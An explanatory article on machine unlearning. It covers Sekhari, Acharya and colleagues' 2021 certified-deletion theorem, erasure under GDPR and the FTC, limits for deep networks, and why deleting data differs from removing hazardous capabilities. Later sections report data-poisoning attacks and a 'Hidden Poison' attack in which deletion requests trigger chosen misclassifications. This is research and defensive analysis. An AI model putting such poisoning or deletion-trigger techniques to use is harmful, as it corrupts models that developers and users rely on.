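# Jayadev Acharya's provable unlearning results and what they imply for removing data and capabilities from AI models

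## What Acharya and coauthors proved about deleting training data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it. The obvious method is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. For a large model, that can take weeks and cost millions, so researchers look for faster, cheaper methods and then have to show that these remove the influence of the chosen data or knowledge.

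Jayadev Acharya and Ayush Sekhari of Cornell University, Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo and Ananda Theertha Suresh of Google Research gave a proof of this kind for one class of models. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) showed that a developer can delete many training examples at once, without going back to the training data, and still have a model that predicts well on new examples. The theorem is about deleting data and does not cover attempts to remove a capability, such as hazardous knowledge, from a model, which people now also call "unlearning".

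### Whether erasure reaches a trained model

The demand for deletion came from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies only on certain grounds. According to *Right of deletion*, a notice from the Spanish tax office, Agencia Tributaria, these include that the organisation no longer needs the data, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions that include freedom of expression, legal obligations and public health.

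A company can easily erase a customer's row from its database, but it may still be running a model trained on that row. By 2021, researchers knew that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model. Sekhari and colleagues asked whether the law requires companies to act on the model too, and pointed to a recent American case.

In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely, and that it had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The proposed order required the company to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without express consent, and any facial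 recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. The order became final on 6 May 2021. Singer and Goodyear's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* notes that it covered models built even partly from such photos. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted in the Harvard JOLT Digest, called this an "important course correction" after settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep what they had built.

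The FTC imposed the deletion on one company as a remedy for alleged deception. Sekhari and colleagues took the case to suggest that organisations must retrain their models after deleting users' data, which goes well beyond what the FTC ordered.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since addressed whether a trained model can itself contain personal data. The board keeps the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, and it took up the question in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that not every model trained on personal data can be treated as anonymous, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A regulator should therefore accept a claim of anonymity only on evidence that nobody, using reasonable means, can extract the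 personal data of people in the training set or obtain it by querying the model.

The EDPB holds that when a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators may order the developer to erase that part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. The people concerned can also request deletion under Article 17. However, if running the model demonstrably involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. The EDPB's opinion includes unlearning as a voluntary safeguard. A developer can let people report that a model has reproduced their data, then try unlearning techniques in response.

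Newer documents have not settled the matter. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a July 2026 draft, list limits on memorisation and help with exercising individual rights as possible safeguards, but have no section on erasure from trained models. The board also put its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* out for comment until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that, under this draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use. If regulators apply this to model parameters, a model's legal status could change with its owner. In Britain, the Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists data subject rights as one of the five topics they cover.

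So a regulator can require erasure to extend to a trained model, and can even order the model destroyed, but it decides case by case and considers what is feasible. A developer would presumably have a strong argument against destruction if they could prove that an altered model is as good as a retrained one, and the theorem offers this kind of proof.

### Defining deletion

Training a model means choosing parameters that make a loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on an example. Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of parameters, and m is the size of the forget set, which contains the examples to delete. The remaining examples are the retained data. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every local minimum is also a global one. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses.

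The simplest convex problem is estimating an average. Let the model be a single number w and the loss on an example z be (w − z)². The best w is the mean of the examples, and deleting m of them takes one line of arithmetic:

new mean = n/(n − m) × (old mean − sum of deleted values/n)

The mean of the examples 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5. The developer can delete the 8 by computing 4/3 × (5 − 8/4) = 4, which is the mean of 2, 4 and 6. This requires only the old mean, the number of examples and the value to delete. It is exact unlearning because the result is identical to that of retraining from scratch.

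Exactness does not guarantee good predictions, though. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. Suppose 1,000 people each contribute one flip of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and 500 of the flips are heads. The mean is 0.5, the best possible prediction for the next flip. If 200 people who flipped heads then ask for deletion, the formula returns 300/800 = 0.375, which is the correct mean of the retained data but a worse description of the coin. In general, when half of n flips are heads and m heads are deleted, the estimate falls by m/(2(n − m)). Earlier work had aimed for a low loss on the retained data, a measure by which a model could score perfectly even after a developer deleted all but one of the examples. Sekhari and colleagues instead aimed for a low loss on examples the model has never seen.

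They also needed a definition of deletion looser than exactness, since an exact and cheap formula like the one for the mean rarely exists. They adapted one from differential privacy, a guarantee that a training result barely depends on any one example, which developers usually obtain by adding random noise. A training method and a deletion method together satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning, also called certified unlearning, if for every forget set of at most m examples and every set W of possible models

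Pr(unlearned model is in W) ≤ e^ε × Pr(reference model is in W) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The reference model never used the forget set: it is what comes out when the developer trains on the retained data alone and then runs the deletion method with an empty request. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no property of the released model is more than about 11 per cent likelier under one history than under the other, so an observer can hardly tell which one took place. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero.

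The empty request in the 2021 definition matters because it allows the developer to add noise only at the deletion step. Ginart and colleagues, who introduced the probabilistic definition in 2019, had compared the unlearned model with the direct output of training. Under their definition, the developer has to add noise during training and accept a worse model even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

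Deletion capacity is the largest number of examples, m, for which a method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning and keeps its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable, even when the worst possible m examples are deleted. In the coin example, the excess loss is the square of the error in the estimate, so the 200 deletions produce an excess loss of 0.125² ≈ 0.016, which is above the 0.01 limit. For that sample, the simple averaging formula stays within the limit for up to 166 deletions.

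### The algorithm

The developer first trains as usual, finding the parameters ŵ that minimise the average loss over all n examples. Before discarding the data, the developer also computes the Hessian of the loss at ŵ. This matrix of second derivatives describes the loss's curvature in every direction. For a model with d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries regardless of the dataset's size, so 10,000 parameters give 100 million entries.

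When a deletion request arrives, the users who make it hand over their own examples again. From the stored Hessian, which describes the average curvature over all the data, the developer subtracts the curvature that the forget set contributed:

Ĥ = (n × stored Hessian − sum of the forget set's Hessians)/(n − m)

This leaves the curvature of the retained data, still measured at ŵ. The developer also needs the slope of the retained data's loss at ŵ. Convex training ends at the minimum, where the slopes of all n examples sum to zero, so the slope of the retained data is exactly minus the slope of the forget set. The developer can therefore compute it without any retained examples.

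Slope and curvature are what Newton's method needs. It treats the loss as an exact quadratic bowl and jumps straight to the bottom:

w̄ = ŵ + Ĥ⁻¹ × (sum of the forget set's gradients)/(n − m)

For the four numbers above, the gradient of the deleted example is 2 × (5 − 8) = −6 and the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the step gives 5 + (1/2) × (−6/3) = 4. The answer is exact because the loss is quadratic. For other losses the result is slightly off, so the developer adds Gaussian noise to every parameter to hide the error before releasing the model.

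Sekhari and colleagues call this a "paradox of storing and using information in order to delete it", and took their title from it.

### Why the step misses by so little

Three constants describe the loss. L bounds its steepness: moving the parameters by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Lr. λ is the least curvature the bowl has in any direction. M bounds how fast the curvature changes from place to place, and it is zero for a perfect quadratic. In these terms the Newton step lands within

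2ML²m²/(λ³n²)

of the parameters that retraining from scratch would give.

The first part of the proof bounds r, the distance between the old minimum and the retrained one. Moving that far raises the total loss over all n examples by at least λnr²/2, because the average loss has curvature of at least λ. The move lowers the loss on the retained data, so the increase must come from the m deleted examples, whose total loss can rise by at most mLr. Combining these two bounds gives r ≤ 2mL/(λn). The second part bounds the error from the quadratic approximation. Over a distance r, the approximation gets the slope wrong by at most Mr²/2, and dividing by the minimum curvature λ gives a position error of at most Mr²/(2λ). Substituting the bound on r gives the formula.

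The bound on the Newton step's error is proportional to the square of the fraction of data deleted. If L, M and λ are all 1, deleting 1,000 examples out of a million can move the minimum by up to 0.002, but the Newton step lands within 0.000002 of the new minimum.

The noise only has to mask the error in the estimate of the new minimum. Its standard deviation is the bound above multiplied by √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, a standard formula from differential privacy for making two nearby points statistically hard to tell apart. A method based on differential privacy alone does not use information about which examples are to be deleted, so its noise has to mask the full distance the minimum moves, which is of order m/n rather than m²/n².

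### How many examples can go

The capacity follows from what the noise costs. Noise of size σ in each of d parameters displaces the model by about σ√d in total, and the loss rises in proportion. With σ of order m²/n², the cost stays below a fixed limit as long as m is at most of order n/d^(1/4). With σ of order m/n, as in differential privacy, m can be only of order n/d^(1/2). For a million examples and 10,000 parameters that comes to about 100,000 deletions against 10,000, ignoring constants, ε and logarithms. The full statement of the theorem is a capacity of at least

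c × n√ε/(d log(1/δ))^(1/4)

where c depends on the properties of the loss. The dependence on ε is better too: the capacity under differential privacy shrinks in proportion to ε itself, so demanding a closer match costs more there.

A better use of differential privacy cannot close the gap in general. Sekhari and colleagues cite a result of Bassily and colleagues (2019) which implies that, for some problems, no method that ignores the forget set can delete even one example unless n exceeds a constant times √d/ε. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a differentially private model doesn't need to be changed when someone requests deletion, and it also protects people who never make a request.

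Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some convex problems the capacity is at most cn, for a constant c below 1, even for a method that keeps all the retained data and can retrain at will. Their argument is much like the one with the coin flips. It uses two populations whose ranges mostly overlap and whose means differ slightly. Someone who chooses the deletions can remove the examples that fall outside the overlap. Samples from the two populations then look alike, so no algorithm can determine which mean to report. Sekhari and colleagues leave open whether d^(1/4) is the best possible dependence on the number of parameters.

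### Where the guarantee stops

The constants omitted from the headline figure can be large. The bound on the distance between the updated model and a retrained one has λ³ in its denominator, where λ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a loss with a tenth of the minimum curvature has a bound 1,000 times larger. For convex losses with no minimum curvature, Sekhari and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to create some, and they set λ according to the number of deletions the developer expects. Planning for more deletions requires a heavier penalty, which weakens the accuracy guarantee for the original model even if the requests never come.

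The algorithm can also take more computation than retraining. In the published version, Sekhari and colleagues note that this happens when the larger of m⁵d² and m^(4+ω) exceeds λ⁴n²ε, if retraining uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method. Here ω, between 2 and 2.38, is the exponent in the number of operations needed to multiply matrices. If λ and ε are set to 1 and constants are ignored, a model with 10,000 parameters (d) trained on a million examples (n) meets that condition from the seventh deletion (m = 7). They expect their algorithm to take less computation than retraining when n is much larger than d. It always saves storage, because retraining requires the developer to keep the whole dataset.

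The theorem is also limited to a single batch of deletions, all arriving together. Sekhari and colleagues left a stream of requests to future work. A stream is harder to handle because, after the first deletion, the released model is only a noisy point near a minimum. The slopes no longer sum to zero there, so the remaining data's total slope can't be computed from the deleted points alone. They also left non-convex losses, including those of deep neural networks, to future work.

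The definition also limits the guarantee to the released model, so it doesn't cover anything else the developer holds. Even after an exact deletion, someone who knows that four numbers had mean 5 and that the remaining three have mean 4 can compute 4 × 5 − 3 × 4 = 8 and recover the deleted example. The stored Hessian has the same problem, because the developer computed it from all the data, including the forget set. Subtracting the forget set's curvature removes its influence completely only if the curvature is the same everywhere, as in linear regression with squared error. Otherwise, the remaining curvature was still measured at ŵ, which depends on the deleted examples. Whether such a matrix counts as personal data would presumably depend on the EDPB's test of what anyone could reasonably extract from it. A cautious developer would destroy the old model and Hessian after handling a deletion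 request, but would then lack what the method needs to handle the next one.

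## How far the guarantee extends to deep networks and language models

The 2021 theorem covers models with a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss. Deep networks, including language models, do not have convex losses, and most of the theorem's other assumptions fail for them too. Researchers have since proved that other methods achieve certified unlearning for some deep networks, but these methods add so much noise that it is hard to keep the model accurate.

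### The premises, one by one

The proof works only if λ, the least curvature of the loss in any direction, is positive. Even a network with two weights can fail this condition. Suppose the network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the developer trains it to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is (uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly, so the loss is flat along that curve and the least curvature there is zero. At u = v = 0, the curvature is −2 in the direction where both weights grow together. Larger networks have similar flat directions wherever one layer can grow while the next shrinks to compensate. The bound on the Newton step's error has λ³ in its denominator, so it gives no limit when λ is zero.

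Sekhari and colleagues added a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to convex losses without a minimum curvature. In the two-weight network, λ must reach 2 to cancel the negative curvature at the origin. At that value, the best weights are u = v = 0, and the network outputs zero for every input. Ordinary penalties are thousands of times weaker. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues used 0.0005 in their experiments for *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025). Even if that guaranteed a minimum curvature of 0.0005, the error bound, which is divided by the cube of the curvature, would be 8 billion times larger than at a curvature of 1. For 1,000 deletions from a million examples, with L and M equal to 1, the bound would rise from 0.000002 to 16,000.

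The constants L and M, which limit the loss's steepness and how fast its curvature changes, are also a problem. The steepness of (uv − 1)² grows without limit as the weights grow, but a developer can fix that by keeping the weights within a bounded region. M is harder to obtain because many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so the loss has kinks where the second derivative does not exist.

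The algorithm also assumes that training reached the exact minimum, but developers usually stop training a network before that. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) points out that the leftover error carries over into certificates based on a Newton step and may make them vacuous. The paper's alternative tracks how strongly each example influenced the model during training. Its theory covers convex losses, and the experiments used features from a frozen image network. The noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold between deleted examples, so a method that sets the noise for the worst case adds far more than most requests need.

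The Hessian is also hard to store. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up about 128 exabytes at two bytes each. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) say that methods that need the Hessian are intractable for large models, as are methods that compute the gradient over the whole dataset at every step.

In the capacity formula, the number of examples that can be deleted shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that root is about 300, so if the other premises held, a developer with a trillion training examples could still delete around 3 billion of them, ignoring constants.

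### Certified unlearning without convexity

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by limiting what the unlearning procedure can do. The developer first clips the model, scaling its parameters down if their overall size (norm) exceeds a limit C₀. A model trained without the forget set would go through the same step, so the two models start at most 2C₀ apart.

Next, the developer fine-tunes on the retained data for T steps at learning rate γ, clipping every gradient to a norm of at most C₁ and adding Gaussian noise after each step. One step can increase the distance between the two models by at most 2γC₁, however irregular the loss is, and the noise makes the models harder to tell apart. Once the certificate holds, the developer can continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data without weakening the guarantee, because this training never uses the forget set.

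Without weight decay, noise of the following variance in each parameter at each step is sufficient:

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)/(ε²T) × (C₀ + C₁γT)²

Setting γ = C₀/(C₁T) makes the bracket equal to 2C₀. With C₀ = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 1,000, the variance is about 0.41 and the standard deviation about 0.64. In a model with a million parameters, the noise added in one step has a norm of about 640, while the clipped model has a norm of at most 1. Raising C₀ does not help, because the noise grows in proportion.

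Taking more steps reduces the noise in each step, but the total noise still has a standard deviation of about 20 per parameter. The clipped gradients can move the whole model by a distance of at most 1. At this setting, the noisy phase would erase nearly everything the model had learned, and the ordinary fine-tuning would have to rebuild it.

That formula is a simplified, loose bound, and the experiments use tighter accounting, but the noise is still much larger than the clipped parameters. One experiment on MNIST (handwritten digits) clipped a network of about 4,000 parameters to a norm of 0.01, then added noise with a norm of about 1.8. The experiments on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) used a network of 20,000 parameters. In the plotted run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining after about one epoch (one pass through the data)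 of ordinary fine-tuning.

Each experiment on these small networks deleted a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On CIFAR-10, the clipped-gradient method took 10 epochs to reach 40 per cent accuracy, while retraining from scratch took 18. To reach 50 per cent, the method took 23 epochs and retraining took 30. Both accuracies are low for the task, and the method's advantage shrank as the target rose.

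Koloskova and colleagues also used ResNet-18, a standard image network, but unlearned only a small three-layer head on top of it. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part was trained on public data, without the forget set. The saving was smaller still on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, where the method reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 epochs and retraining took 34. They acknowledge that the noise makes very large models harder to handle.

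Mu and Klabjan object that this certificate is weaker than closeness to a retrained model. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same clipping and noise, so both may predict badly. A method that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy this definition perfectly. The 2021 definition also runs the deletion method on the retrained model, but Sekhari and colleagues proved separately that the result predicts well. Koloskova and colleagues support the accuracy of their method only with experiments.

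Mu and Klabjan analyse an alternative, which is to rewind training. The developer saves a checkpoint partway through training, returns to it when a request arrives, and repeats the remaining steps on the retained data. The checkpoint still carries some influence from the forget set, so the developer must add noise at the end to mask it. The result is close to a retrained model even for non-convex losses, and the method always takes fewer steps than retraining. However, the loss must be smooth, without kinks, and the developer must also add noise to the original model. The required noise can be large, since it includes a factor of 1/√δ (about 316 for δ = 10⁻⁵) when the proof bounds only the average squared distance between the two models.

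### Why accuracy collapses

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent and did not recover after 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

They attribute this partly to the worst-case form of the guarantee. The clipping proof holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If T steps of unlearning from the trained model nearly always give good accuracy, then T steps from random weights must too, because the chance of failure can be at most e^ε times as large, plus 2δ. With ε = 1, a 1 per cent failure rate becomes at most about 2.7 per cent. Starting from random weights is retraining, so a method with this kind of certificate can't reliably reach good accuracy in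 far fewer steps than the fastest way of retraining.

I would be wrong to read the CIFAR-10 savings above as knowledge carried over from the old model, if this argument is right.

If noisy fine-tuning reliably reaches 40 per cent accuracy in 10 epochs starting from the trained model, it must do so almost as reliably starting from random weights, which means the 18-epoch baseline was not the fastest way to retrain.

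Dolgova and Stich make two changes. They divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time until all have received it. The noise per parameter stays the same, but with four equal blocks the norm of each step's noise is halved. They also replace the clipping limit with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one CIFAR-10 class this way, test accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for retraining, and the run took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

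The certificate's reliability depends on that estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs. If the estimate later proves too low, the developer can calculate a weaker certificate for the same model without repeating the unlearning. The training runs use far more compute than a single deletion, so the developer would presumably have to reuse the estimate for many similar requests to save any compute.

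The networks in these experiments have at most about 11 million parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters has roughly 700 times as many, so adding the same amount of noise to each parameter would make the norm of the total noise about 27 times larger.

### How accurate any certified method can be

Even where the loss is convex, the 2021 paper left open how accurate the best possible method would be. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, have nearly settled this. Kamath also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Their result covers losses whose curvature has a positive minimum and a finite maximum, and it lets the developer keep all the data. For the worst choice of m deletions, the smallest achievable excess error on new data is

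1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2))

up to constants and the condition number, which is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. The first term is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample, and the second is the price of deletion. The table compares this optimum with the guarantees for other methods, ignoring constants. The last column takes a million examples, 1,000 deletions, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1.

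| Method | Excess error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 100 |
| Newton step | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0001 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000002 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000002 |

In this example the exponential factor is 0.9998, so no method can predict meaningfully better than retraining. That remains true until ε is comparable to d. The Newton step's advantage over retraining is therefore lower storage and computation. Earlier work had no bound on retraining's error to compare the Newton step with.

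ε has to be comparable to d for a geometric reason. Regehr and colleagues construct many populations in which most examples are zero and the rest all point in one direction, which differs for each population. Deleting every nonzero example leaves data that look the same for every population, so the unlearned model must resemble the same reference model in each case. Accuracy on every population would require the reference model's distribution to put some probability near every possible direction. But the number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with d, and the certificate allows probabilities to differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

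When ε is far larger than d, the optimal method beats retraining, but mostly because it forgets little. It usually returns a random point close to the original model, which was trained on all the data. The method still satisfies the definition because the reference run occasionally returns a point from a much wider region that covers every place the original model could have been. With 10,000 parameters, the exponential factor falls to one half only when ε is about 3,466. A certificate with that ε is little evidence of deletion, because it allows an outcome to be e³⁴⁶⁶ times more likely under one history than under the other.

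Regehr and colleagues leave the non-convex case open. They also do not know the lowest achievable error when storage or computation is limited, or whether a method can reach their optimum without a full pass over the data. These are the conditions under which a developer would want an alternative to retraining.

### Unlearning without the retained data

Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding both need the retained data. A developer who has discarded it, or who downloaded a model someone else trained, may have only the model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no method using only these can guarantee unlearning for every learning algorithm.

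Their simplest example is a learner that places a threshold on a line at the leftmost positive example. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 90. Both produce a threshold of 3. If someone deletes the example at 3, retraining gives 4 in the first case and 90 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and forget set both times, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs, which cannot be close to both 4 and 90.

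A model could get around this by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues construct a case with n examples spread over N possible positions, in which the ordinary threshold contains log(N/n) bits of information about the dataset. Supporting up to m deletions in this case takes on the order of m log(N/n) bits. If N/n is 1,024, that is 10 bits for ordinary learning and around 10,000 bits for supporting up to 1,000 deletions.

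The same problem affects ridge regression, which has a strongly convex loss. This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm also keeps the Hessian, which contains information that the fitted model lacks.

The impossibility result applies to guarantees that must hold for every dataset and every deletion request, so it does not rule out success in particular cases, such as when the request is easy or the developer can generate a substitute for the missing data. Large networks memorise some of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a certified method could use this memorisation.

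Many unlearning methods have no certificate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on preventing or removing memorisation and found that many methods without proofs produce only shallow forgetting, which small changes to the parameters can reverse. One common approach, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to do worse on the forget set, and some versions alternate this with ordinary training on the retained data.

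*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 models unlearned in these ways with 100 retrained ones, using a small image network on CIFAR-10. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. A few appeared to delete 10 random examples, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the results with retrained models. For one other forget set, containing 0.2 per cent of the data, some runs that included ordinary training worked with about a quarter of the computation that retraining needs.

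When the forget set is chosen at random, making the model fail on it is the wrong goal. A retrained model has never seen those examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any other new data. For 5,000 random examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by 3 percentage points or more is below 0.03 per cent. If a retrained model would classify 90 per cent of new images correctly, pushing accuracy on the forget set far below 90 per cent makes the unlearned model less like the retrained one. This criticism does not apply to certified methods, which don't try to make the model fail on the forget set.

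Unlearning can work less well when the forget set is chosen for similarity. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analysed logistic regression in which the forget set is correlated with part of the retained data. For some sizes of forget set, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training moves the model away from the retrained one from the first step, so stopping early does not help and the developer would do better to leave the model unchanged.

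## Why deleting data is different from removing a capability

Suppose a developer had a certified unlearning method that worked on a large language model, with a negligible ε and no loss of accuracy. The developer could then prove that the model is statistically almost the same as one that never saw the forget set. But the model might still be able to do something dangerous, because a model that never saw those documents might be able to do it too.

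### What the certificate implies

Certified unlearning limits how far the unlearned model can differ from a reference model that never used the forget set. The limit holds for any property of the model, including whether it can pass an exam on dangerous pathogens. But the definition allows the reference model to pass that exam, either because other documents cover the same material or because the model can infer the answers from the rest of its training data.

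*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image generation. The model CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those images are personal photographs in which the character appears.

If the reference model keeps a capability, the certificate guarantees that the unlearned model keeps it too. For example, if the reference model fails the pathogen exam 1 per cent of the time, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model can fail at most about 1.1 per cent of the time. A stricter certificate brings the two figures closer. Likewise, if the reference model passes only 1 per cent of the time, the unlearned model can pass at most about 1.1 per cent of the time.

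The accuracy guarantee in the 2021 theorem can also conflict with capability removal. Sekhari and colleagues wanted low loss on new examples from the population that produced the original data, including the forget set. In their coin example, they count the lower estimate after deleting heads as damage, though it would be progress for someone trying to make the model forget that coins land heads. If the population includes questions about pathogens, a model that stops answering them has become less accurate by this measure. The 2021 paper does not discuss capabilities, so this is an inference from its definitions.

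### A medical record and a pathogen

If a hospital trains a model on a million patient records and one patient later withdraws consent, the forget set is a single record, and the hospital knows which one. Once the hospital removes that record's influence on the model, it has done what the patient asked.

The model may still guess correctly that this patient has diabetes, because it has learned from other patients how age, weight and blood pressure relate to the disease. Bogen and colleagues argue that this may not matter if the patient's complaint was about consent, provided the other patients agreed to the use of their data. If the complaint is that the model reveals the patient's health, the developer has to restrict its outputs instead. It can also be unclear which data a request covers. A company asked to delete someone's photographs, for example, has to decide whether to include pictures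 of other people in which that person appears in the background.

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from helping anyone produce a dangerous virus. The relevant knowledge is spread over thousands of papers, as well as textbooks, theses and news reports, and most of these are ordinary virology. A deletion method needs the forget set as an input, and nobody can list it. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since the 2021 theorem allows for large forget sets. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but deleting all of high-school chemistry would remove far too much. The developer could still choose some documents and obtain a certificate for deleting them, but it would not cover the same knowledge in the documents that remain.

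A model can learn part of a capability from small remnants of data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless documents that pass a filter.

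### Failing at a task without forgetting the data

A model can also fail at a task, or refuse to do it, while its weights still depend on the data. The simplest case is an output filter, a separate program that blocks certain answers from reaching the user but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Failure on the forget set is weak evidence of deletion, because the right score depends on what the developer deletes, as Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. A model retrained without the deleted data should fail on a whole class of images it has never seen, but not on images deleted at random. Its score on images the original model got wrong is unpredictable.

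Pawelczyk and colleagues, who include Kamath and Sekhari from the 2021 paper, tested eight approximate methods by planting altered examples in the training data and then using each method to delete them. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews. Each method could use up to a tenth of the original training compute. None removed the effects of every kind of planted data. Most of the methods did well on a standard membership test, which predicts whether an example was in the training set from the model's loss on it, but a more sensitive test showed that the planted data still influenced the model.

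Further training on the retained data restored much of the accuracy lost to planted data. In one experiment, planted data had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7 per cent. Ten epochs of further training raised it to 87.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent from retraining. The same method usually failed to remove the influence of data planted to cause one specific error, even though overall accuracy stayed competitive. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this failure.

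*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas, Acharya, Kamath and Sekhari, 2022), Acharya's second paper on unlearning, found that deleting data can itself trigger harmful behaviour. In the attack, someone contributes data to a training set and later asks the developer to delete part of it. Before the request, the model correctly classifies an image the attacker has chosen. After the developer complies by retraining from scratch, the new model misclassifies that image.

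Di and colleagues first tested this on a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier with a convex loss, using a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their results imply that the whole attack worked in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on the settings, while overall accuracy stayed near 81.6 per cent. They then tried six neural networks on the full CIFAR-10. For four of the networks, the original model had shown no sign of the error in at least 70 per cent of the runs where it appeared after deletion. For the other two, the figure was about 30 per cent. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class sets of larger photographs, the whole attack worked in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of runs, though the number of runs was small.

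The deletion was exact in these experiments, so a better unlearning method would not have prevented the error. Di and colleagues expect the attack to work against any provable unlearning method, because such methods are designed to produce a model close to one retrained without the deleted data. They treat this as a security problem and do not discuss hazardous capabilities, but their result implies that a certified model can be no safer than a model trained only on the retained data.

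### What retraining without the data achieves

A certificate can show that a capability is gone only if a model trained without the forget set would lack it. In experiments on filtering pretraining data, developers test this condition directly by removing documents on a topic before training the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the largest language models in these experiments for *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers' stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or about 8 per cent of documents in the main training phase.

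O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the public version, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they built stricter versions. The filtered models scored at chance on a version that prevents them from comparing the options. On a multiple-choice version without the easily guessed questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

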